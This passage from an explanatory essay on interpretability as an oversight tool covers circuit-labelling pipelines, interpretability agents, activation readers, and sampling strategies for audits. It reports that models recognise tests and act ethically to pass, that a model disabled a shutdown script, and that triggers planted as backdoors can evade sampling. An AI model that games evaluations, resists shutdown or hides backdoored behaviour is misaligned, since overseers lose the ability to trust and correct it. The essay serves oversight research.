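The pipeline did much worse on addition, where earlier work had shown roughly what the graphs should contain. Patel and colleagues ran it on about 200 addition problems, and a language model sorted the names of the resulting groups. Only 12 of 1,885 groups were named for a step in the arithmetic. Most were named for something visible in the problem, such as "plus signs", or for a number to output. Yet on 20 of these graphs, the groups scored 87% on feature detection and 70% on text detection. A group of features for plus signs scores well because it is easy to recognise, but it doesn't show how the model adds. Patel and colleagues conclude that the scores measure whether a group is coherent, and a coherent group can be useless as an explanation.

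One reason for the failure is probably the text examples, which had already misled human analysts about addition features. Another is that the pipeline sorts features by their descriptions alone and ignores their layers, token positions and edges, which a person would use. This may not matter much for the Dallas question, because the groups "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin" already suggest the order of the steps.

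The two-step questions about capitals are therefore a favourable test. The pipeline found the middle step in 97 of 100 graphs, and in two of the other three it overlooked features that a person found in the graph. The language model could have guessed from the question that there should be a Texas group, although it was instructed to take names from the feature descriptions. The steering results also suggest that the groups were more than guesses. But an overseer would most want to find the steps that nobody expects, and questions with a known middle step can't show how often the pipeline misses those.

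The pipeline's results also depend on the units of the graph. When Patel and colleagues ran it on neurons for the same 100 questions, it grouped only 22% of the neurons, compared with 60% of transcoder features. On a question about Burlington, it found a Vermont group among the transcoder features but not among the neurons.

### Choosing which graphs to read

To narrow their 1,000 Wikipedia graphs down to ten, Patel and colleagues had GPT-5.4, a larger model, score each graph from 1 to 10 on five criteria:

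- a hidden intermediate concept or a chain of several steps
- several candidate answers competing in parallel
- concepts more abstract than the words of the prompt
- a mechanism that a knowledgeable person wouldn't expect
- any other interesting structure.

The researchers found two of the ten graphs interesting: the "North Fork" graph and one in which the model was completing "won the Academy Award for Best". The second graph had separate groups for several award categories, such as documentaries and animated films, and the model seemed to be promoting all of them at once.

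Annotating the 1,000 graphs would have cost around $50, at about five cents each, and it left a person only ten to read. But there is no estimate of how many interesting graphs the screener rejected. A person could make one by reading a random sample of the other 990. Even if all the graphs in a sample of 50 were dull, up to about 6% of the 990, or nearly 60 graphs, could still be interesting, at 95% confidence. Reading the 50 would take about 100 hours, at two hours each.

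The annotator's mistakes carry over into screening, because the screener sees only group names and a sample of feature descriptions. A wrong label can make an ordinary graph look surprising. An unusual method of addition would look dull if all its groups had coarse labels like "plus signs". Patel and colleagues had pruned these graphs heavily, keeping only features with 40% of the total influence. They had also used only snippets that the model completed correctly, so an overseer looking for the causes of errors would have to choose the prompts differently.

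### Agents that run experiments

An interpretability agent is a language model that can call software tools, look at the results and decide what to try next. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built one from Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it six circuits from published studies, whose components were mostly attention heads. For each component, the agent could inspect attention patterns, see which tokens the component promoted, and replace its activity with values from another prompt. In each round, the agent proposed three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments. It made about 14 tool calls per component.

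Another language model, GPT-5, then matched the agent's explanations to those in the original studies. The agent often agreed with the human researchers, but no more consistently than the same model did when it was given a fixed set of results and answered in one go. The extra experiments may still have been useful, since Haklay and colleagues identify several problems with comparing an agent to published work.

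**The published answer may be wrong.** One study describes an attention head in the small model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. On 150 new texts, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent graded against the published description would lose marks for reporting this accurately.

**The agent may already know the circuit it is asked to explain.** One of the six tasks is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When asked directly, Claude could list the heads in this well-known circuit and their functions without running any experiment. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of recalling the circuit, so both models may have been trained on the same paper about it. During the analysis, Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations didn't use the paper's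 terms.

The judge chose among only two to seven published descriptions per circuit, so it had a fair chance of matching even a vague explanation to the right one.

Haklay and colleagues mixed the agent's experimental results with scrambled ones to see how much it relied on memory. Accuracy hardly changed until the scrambled share exceeded 70%, then fell substantially, so the agent must have used the evidence to some extent. When less was scrambled, it may have relied on memory or still been able to see the pattern.

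They also propose a test that needs no published answer. Attention heads in the same group should do the same job, so swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. By this measure, the agent's groups were better than random ones but usually worse than the experts'. The test checks only the grouping, so a group of interchangeable heads can still have the wrong description.

Another way to avoid recall is to use circuits that nobody has published. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* uses 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs, such as calculating what fraction of the letters so far are "x". An agent called HyVE gets the circuit and some examples, but not the program. It observes each component, forms a hypothesis and tests it by intervening. The table shows how HyVE did with four language models.

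| Language model | Correct role category | Description quality (0 to 1) | Task identified | Code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

A partly right description scores 0.5, so even the best agents averaged only slightly better than partly right. Their hypotheses usually fitted what they had observed, and they had most of their trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run, whereas Claude's weaker tests nearly always ran. These circuits have two components on average and ten at most, far fewer than the number of nodes in an attribution graph.

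A correct final answer is also poor evidence that an agent investigated the model. The paper compares HyVE with Claude Code, a general coding agent, on 31 of the tasks. The two identified the task equally often, but Claude Code intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In another 12 it only observed the model, and in the remaining four it worked out the answer from the examples without loading the model.

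Good results on circuits in small transformers may not carry over to circuits in real language models. When HyVE explained a ten-component circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers, Claude got eight components right and GPT-5.4 got six. Gemini, which had identified the most tasks on the small transformers, got one right and seven wrong. It often treated signals that were only correlated with the answer as causes of it.

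### Models that read activity directly

Some researchers train a language model to answer questions about another model's internal activity instead of building a graph of it. The answers describe what the model represents at some point, but not how it got there. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such readers on about a million examples. In one test, the model being studied had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used internal activity. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrong, don't express uncertainty and don't reveal the mechanism.

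These readers are hard to evaluate because internal activity contains traces of the prompt. A reader can reconstruct the text from those traces and answer from that, as any language model could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* calls this text inversion. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some tasks, descriptions of the activity added nothing to what the prompt already revealed. The secret word is a better test because it never appears in the prompt.

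In a natural language autoencoder, one language model turns a model's internal activity into text, and another tries to rebuild the activity from the text alone (*From Correlation to Cause*, 2026). Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction. The texts are easy to read, but they contain false claims about the prompt at a rate that doesn't fall with training.

A text can get a detail wrong and still lead to the right reconstruction. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether a monitor model could recognise the true account of a piece of activity. The monitor chose the true account over accounts of other activity in all 320 comparisons. It did so only 56% to 64% of the time when the alternative was a fluent account of the same activity with one, two or four false claims, where guessing would give 50%. A person who reads such an account can be fairly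 sure that it belongs to the conversation in question, but not that any particular sentence in it is true. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims, and also found that long training can make the method worse at some auditing tasks.

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose answers are easier to check. The system first reduces the model's activity at each token to 16 active concepts from a dictionary of 32,768. A second part receives only these concepts and answers questions about the model, so a person can look up which concepts an answer is based on.

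The researchers tested the decoder on Llama 3.1 8B with 50 harmful requests. The model refused them and typically cited the user's safety, but about half the time the decoder's explanation was concern about legal liability. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that mentioned legal contexts and responsibility. They regard this as supporting evidence, but admit that it is hard to test why a model refused. The label also mentions full stops and future events, so the concept may not be about law at all. Even if it is, it could have been active without causing the refusals.

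The evidence is stronger in their other example, where the model claims that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The decoder sometimes mentioned dates, and concepts for dates were active in over 90% of cases. Earlier researchers had found that suppressing neurons related to dates in the original model corrects the error, which supports the decoder's answer. There is no such experiment for the refusals.

### Trusting the summary

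Suppose an overseer reads only a language model's summary of a circuit: "the model refused because of legal liability". The overseer can easily understand the summary but can't tell from it whether the language model read the circuit correctly. An overseer who relies on such summaries doesn't have to understand a large graph, but must decide whether to trust the language model that read it. There are several ways to justify some trust, and each leaves something unchecked.

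**Steering checks** can expose a summary that is wrong about what a group of features does, as they did for the medical groups in *ADAG* that had the opposite effect from what their labels implied. But steering the groups in a summary doesn't reveal what the summary left out. If the agent chooses its own experiments, it may choose ones that a wrong hypothesis would pass, so the overseer, or at least a separate agent, should choose some of them.

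**Held-out predictions** are a stricter test. The reader predicts what the model will do on new prompts and under new interventions, and the overseer then runs those prompts and interventions. These tests are good at catching common errors but not rare ones. If the summary fails on one prompt in 10,000, a test of 300 random prompts has a 97% chance of missing the failure. A language model predicting from a summary may also ignore it and answer from its own knowledge, as Poché and colleagues' simulators apparently did.

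Independent readers help only if they make different mistakes. Suppose two readers each get 20% of labels wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on only 4% of labels. But if 12% of features have text examples that mislead every reader, both are wrong on nearly 13%, so adding the second reader removes only about a third of the errors.

A judge can likewise share a reader's mistakes. Patel and colleagues repeated their scoring with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, and both also gave the automatic groups higher feature-detection scores than the hand-made ones. The result is therefore unlikely to come only from GPT-5 mini scoring its own work too highly. But the judges presumably all worked from the same kind of descriptions and text examples, so a misleading example could cause errors in all three. HyVE's evaluation uses two judges and takes the lower score, which helps only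 when at least one of them detects the error.

A reader that starts as a copy of the model under study, as in natural language autoencoders, may also share that model's gaps in knowledge or any tendency to hide something.

A person who works from the original graph can check a summary more independently. If someone reread 30 of 1,000 graphs and found three wrong summaries, the best estimate would be that 10% of all summaries are wrong. The true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%, and the overseer still wouldn't know which of the other 970 summaries to distrust.

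**Auditable rules** let a person see how a summary was produced. In probe prompting, each assignment follows from a published threshold. Patel and colleagues' pipeline instructs the language model to leave out grammatical groups unless the prompt or the answer is about grammar. These instructions are also public, so an overseer can read that rule and disagree with it. InterpAgent, the system described in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), records the tests behind each hypothesis about a feature, along with their results.

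An audit trail is useful only if someone reads it, and an agent that makes 14 tool calls per component would leave more than 8,000 calls to read for a graph of 585 features. The conclusion could also be wrong even if every entry is accurate, because the trail doesn't show which important experiments the agent never ran.

These checks work best together. Steering can catch a wrong label that every reader accepted, and a human rereading can catch an omission that steering would miss. Even so, they mostly justify trust in a reader's average performance. An overseer deciding about a single refusal needs to know whether the summary of that refusal is right, so someone has to check the relevant part of the circuit.

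### Explanations that only an AI can use

Language models may eventually be able to use explanations that are faithful but that people can't understand. For example, a language model might use a circuit with 50,000 nodes to correctly predict the effects of new interventions and find the cause of an error, while no person could do the same even after months of study.

How much it matters that people can't use an explanation depends on why they can't. If it is merely too long, an overseer can still check any single step and find out where the explanation goes wrong, without understanding the whole. If the steps involve concepts for which people have no words, the overseer can't check them. A label such as "legal contexts" would only approximate the concept, and the overseer could judge the language model reading the circuit only by its record of correct predictions. That record might be enough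 to raise an alarm or to choose which features to suppress, but not to decide whether the studied model's reasons were acceptable.

Researchers could measure how much people lose by reading a summary instead of the full circuit. They would give the AI reader the full circuit and people the summary, then ask both to predict the results of the same unpublished interventions. If the AI reader gets 90% right and people get 60%, the summary has left out something that matters for prediction. Like human readers, the AI reader would need a baseline score without the circuit.

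## Reading for a specific question or reading everything

How much of a model someone has to read, or have an AI read for them, depends on what they want to know. Someone with a specific question, such as why the model refused a request or whether it internally represented one of its answers as false, can stop once they have an answer reliable enough to act on. But someone who wants assurance that nothing dangerous is present anywhere in the model has to read all of it, because the danger could be in the part they haven't read.

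### The case for reading everything

The argument for exhaustive reading goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of how small networks represent more features than they have neurons. The researchers wanted grounds for saying that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. Testing can't provide them, because it covers only the inputs that someone tries. A complete list of the model's features might do better, roughly as follows:

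1. A model computes with its features, so any circuit for deception must consist of them.
2. With a complete list, researchers could check every feature and how it connects to the others.
3. If they found no circuit for deception, they could conclude that none exists, even for inputs that nobody has tried.

The list of features could also reveal dangers that nobody had thought to ask about. Suppose a model has learned to write insecure code for one particular company. An overseer who asks only why the model refuses some requests would miss this, but someone who goes through every feature might notice one that responds to the company's name in code.

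Another reason, given in *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023), is that people who search for a particular thing tend to find it. One layer of a vision model may have separate detectors for a dog's snout, fur and eyes, which a later layer combines into a detector for dog heads. If a researcher looks for dog heads with a probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity), the probe will succeed even in the earlier layer, because those parts together predict a dog's head very well. A search for deception could go wrong in the same way. Olah therefore prefers to start from individual features and work upwards.

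He doesn't claim that anyone can do this yet. He calls the plan to enumerate every feature a "vague, highly speculative idea".

### What a complete reading would require

A person who spent one minute on each of the 30 million features in the largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku would need 500,000 hours, or 250 working years, to read them all. Olah hopes that features fall into families, such as "token X in language Y", so that a reader could learn the pattern instead of each feature. Language models could also do much of the labelling.

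It is harder to know whether the list is complete. *Toy Models of Superposition* concedes that researchers who extract features from an ordinary model don't know how many to look for. It notes that language models know about people who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens, and a dictionary could easily miss features that rare. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* makes the more basic objection that checking every feature won't show that a model is safe if some of what the model does doesn't consist of features.

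A reader would have to check connections too, because harmless features can form a harmful circuit. Features for a person's name, their address and letter writing are each harmless, but a model could combine them to help a stalker. With thirty million features, there are about 450 trillion pairs to check.

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, whose team studies interpretability at Google DeepMind, asks whether someone would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to rule out deception. One commenter replied that an overseer who understood 99.9% could run only that part, which would make the model less capable but leave nothing hidden in the unexplained remainder that could affect its behavior.

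This is a good idea in principle, but a replacement model that matches the original on only half of the test prompts is not nearly good enough. Another commenter warned that even the explained part could hide information, because a feature's exact level of activity can convey more than its label describes.

### The case for starting from a question

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why Nanda's team stopped pursuing a near-complete account of how models work. The team was disappointed by progress, including its own. Dictionaries still have large errors, and models now work through long chains of thought and use software tools many times, so the whole process is far more complicated than a single output.

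The team recommends choosing problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measuring progress on tasks with a checkable result. Someone following this advice would use their limited hours to read circuits for questions whose answers could change a decision, such as whether to release a model or retrain it. At two hours per graph, a person can read about 20 graphs in a 40-hour week. That could well be enough to change what a developer does if the graphs are chosen to settle one disputed refusal, but it would hardly reduce the number left unread in an attempt to read everything.

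An analyst also has to restate the question as one about a particular output token, because each graph explains only one token. Lindsey and colleagues wanted to know why Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. Haiku learned in training to begin refusals with "I apologize", so they traced the graph back from "I". That token is a reasonable stand-in for the decision to refuse, but an analyst would need a different one if the model began to answer and decided to refuse halfway through.

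*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal post by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the aim of full understanding. It compares question-driven work to finding a fault in a program by printing one value at a time. Each printout answers only the question the programmer thought to ask. A debugger, which lets the programmer inspect the running program, can show that several of their assumptions were wrong. The post also argues that a safety measure may suddenly fail on future models if nobody knows why it works on current ones.

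A commenter on that post doubted that full understanding is possible, because a person can't keep all of a model's detail in mind. Even to answer one question perfectly, anyone would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model makes the answer wrong. This is a good objection to aiming for full understanding, but it also limits what reading for a specific question can show. An answer read off one graph and tested by steering may be good enough for a decision about one refusal, but it can't support the claim that the model will never do something.

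*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* instead argues that measuring success on tasks favours any method that beats simple baselines, whether or not it explains anything. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* partly accepts this concern. In its replies to objections, it agrees that some researchers should pursue basic science out of curiosity, though team members disagree about how many. It argues only that the field currently has too little practical work.

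### Questions that need two prompts

An ordinary graph omits inactive features, so it doesn't contain the answers to some questions, such as why Claude 3.5 Haiku, when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, names one instead of saying that it doesn't know. An analyst can't check every inactive feature, since nearly all of the 30 million features are inactive on any given token.

A contrasting pair of prompts can narrow the search:

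1. Write two prompts that differ only in the point at issue, such as the same question about Michael Jordan and about an invented "Michael Batkin".
2. Collect the features that are active on at least one of them.
3. Find those that are much more active on one prompt than on the other. The "can't answer" features are active for Batkin, but weak or inactive for Jordan.
4. Return to the Jordan prompt and trace what held these features down.

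Lindsey and colleagues found that the "can't answer" features receive input from features that are active on almost any question asked of the assistant. The model therefore seems to decline by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this tendency on the Batkin prompt. On the Jordan prompt, features for known names and known answers suppress it, which allows the model to answer "Basketball".

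Steering mostly supported this account. When the researchers amplified the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features on the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes gave answers such as "Underspecified". But activating the "unfamiliar name" features didn't make the model decline the Jordan question, and the other effects required steering far beyond the features' normal activity. The researchers conclude they have found only part of the mechanism.

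The same features help determine whether a model knew that an answer was false. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named one that he didn't write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. It may have recognised Karpathy's name and treated this as knowing the answer. The false answer would then be a mistake about the model's own knowledge rather than a deliberate lie, and a developer would address the two differently.

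Contrasting prompts work only if the analyst already suspects what makes the difference. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more open search, in which the analyst would switch off active features one at a time and check which inactive ones turn on. Without such a search, a person could read every node of every ordinary graph and still miss a suppressed safeguard.

### Reading a random sample

Random sampling is a possible middle course between a single question and the whole model. Suppose a dangerous mechanism operates on a share p of prompts, and reading always detects it when it does. The chance that n random prompts all miss it is

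(1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. If an analyst reads 300 randomly chosen prompts and never finds the mechanism, then with 95% confidence it occurs on less than about 1% of prompts of that kind. At two hours each, the reading takes 600 hours, or 15 working weeks. The table shows the reading time needed to rule out lower rates.

| Rate to rule out | Prompts | Hours | Working years |
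|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 600 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 | 30 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 6 million | 3,000 |

A developer could manage the first row and perhaps the second. But if a model receives a million requests a day, a rate just under 1% would mean almost 10,000 daily cases. Even one case in a million may be too many if the mechanism could help someone build a weapon.

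The assumption that reading always detects the mechanism is also optimistic. If an analyst detected it only a quarter of the time, in line with Lindsey and colleagues' success rate, 300 readings without a detection would put the mechanism's rate below about 4% of prompts. Bringing that limit back down to 1% would take about 1,200 prompts and 2,400 hours. Each graph covers only one token of the model's answer, so the analyst would miss a mechanism that operates on a different token.

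The estimate fails when a mechanism is deliberately hidden. Suppose someone has trained a model to write insecure code whenever a prompt contains a secret password. If the password never appears in the traffic the analyst samples, the rate there is zero and no number of readings will reveal the mechanism, though someone with the password could still trigger it every time. A model that recognises tests could similarly behave well on any sample that looks like a test. It could also represent its aims in a form that analysts don't recognise, and more reading of the same kind wouldn't help.

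Sampling prompts is still more informative than sampling parts of the model, because a sample of prompts at least gives an estimate for a known kind of use. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* criticises Nanda's earlier suggestion that auditors might detect deception by examining "random bits of the model", arguing that working out an arbitrary circuit, such as the one that completes sentences about Mary and John, would reveal little about deception.

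An overseer can learn more in the same time by sampling where harm is most likely. Suppose 1% of requests give the model control of a company's servers, and the analyst draws all 300 prompts from these. If none shows the mechanism, its rate is below 1% among those requests, so fewer than one in 10,000 of all requests involve both server control and the mechanism. The result doesn't cover the other 99% of requests. Automated screening could help choose where to sample, although it can miss the same things a reader does.

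Software can also combine graphs that nobody reads in full. Lindsey and colleagues computed graphs for 200 harmful prompts and ranked features by their average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused. Features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in software, fed into others that respond to many kinds of harmful requests. Averaging works well for finding what refusals have in common, but a mechanism that appears in only one of the 200 graphs would rank near the bottom.

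### What investigators have used

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to find out whether Claude 3.5 Haiku internally represented a diagnosis when it answered a medical question. They described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and other symptoms, and asked which further symptom to check for. The model answered with visual disturbances. The graph contained features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not name. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model's answer changed to loss of appetite, which fits a different diagnosis.

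In another medical example, the model suggested asking a man with signs of heart failure about chest pain, which helps to separate two possible diagnoses. The researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether the model produced this suggestion by comparing the diagnoses or in some other way.

Researchers have answered other questions with simpler tools. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, Anthropic found misaligned behaviour in 0% of cases. According to Google DeepMind, this was because the model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a single contrasting pair of prompts to derive a steering vector, a pattern of activity that researchers add to or subtract from the model's own. When the team subtracted the pattern for recognising tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose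 to about 8%.

This result mattered for the audit because the tests were no longer measuring what they were supposed to. The researchers needed no attribution graph, and dictionary features did no better than the simple vector. But the 8% may not be the model's true rate. Subtracting the vector only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, and steering can cause bad behaviour as a side effect, so a comparison with random vectors matters here too.

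Blind auditing exercises have a known right answer, which real audits lack. Google DeepMind describes an exercise by Marks and colleagues in which one group of researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and others tried to discover it. Google DeepMind counts finding a hidden goal among the successes of sparse autoencoders, which don't require an attribution graph.

A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* points out that prefilling, which uses only the model's text, also worked well in such an auditing exercise. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. The commenter suspects that this works better on models built for research, because companies train their commercial models much harder to give a good impression. Evidence from inside the model may therefore be more valuable in a real audit than in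 these exercises.

Google DeepMind's researchers explained one behaviour of Gemini 2.5 Pro without needing to look inside the model. While solving a series of maths problems, the model learned that it would be shut down before it could finish them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like an attempt to preserve itself. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied. The written reasoning alone would have been weak evidence, since it may not reflect why a model acts, but changing the prompt tested the explanation directly.

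Nanda also favours probes, which he described in an interview with 80,000 Hours as a simple, boring technique that works. They take little enough compute to run on every request, whereas nobody could spend two hours reading a graph for each one. As in Olah's dog-head example, a probe for deception may respond to something that merely tends to accompany deception. Probes built on dictionary features mostly didn't cope better with unfamiliar data, although Google DeepMind's team had expected them to.

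*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends attribution graphs as a standard tool for researchers who already have trained transcoders and can easily produce graphs. Even then, an analyst would do well to try changing the prompt or using a probe first, and to spend hours reading a graph only when two explanations predict the same behaviour but imply different circuits.
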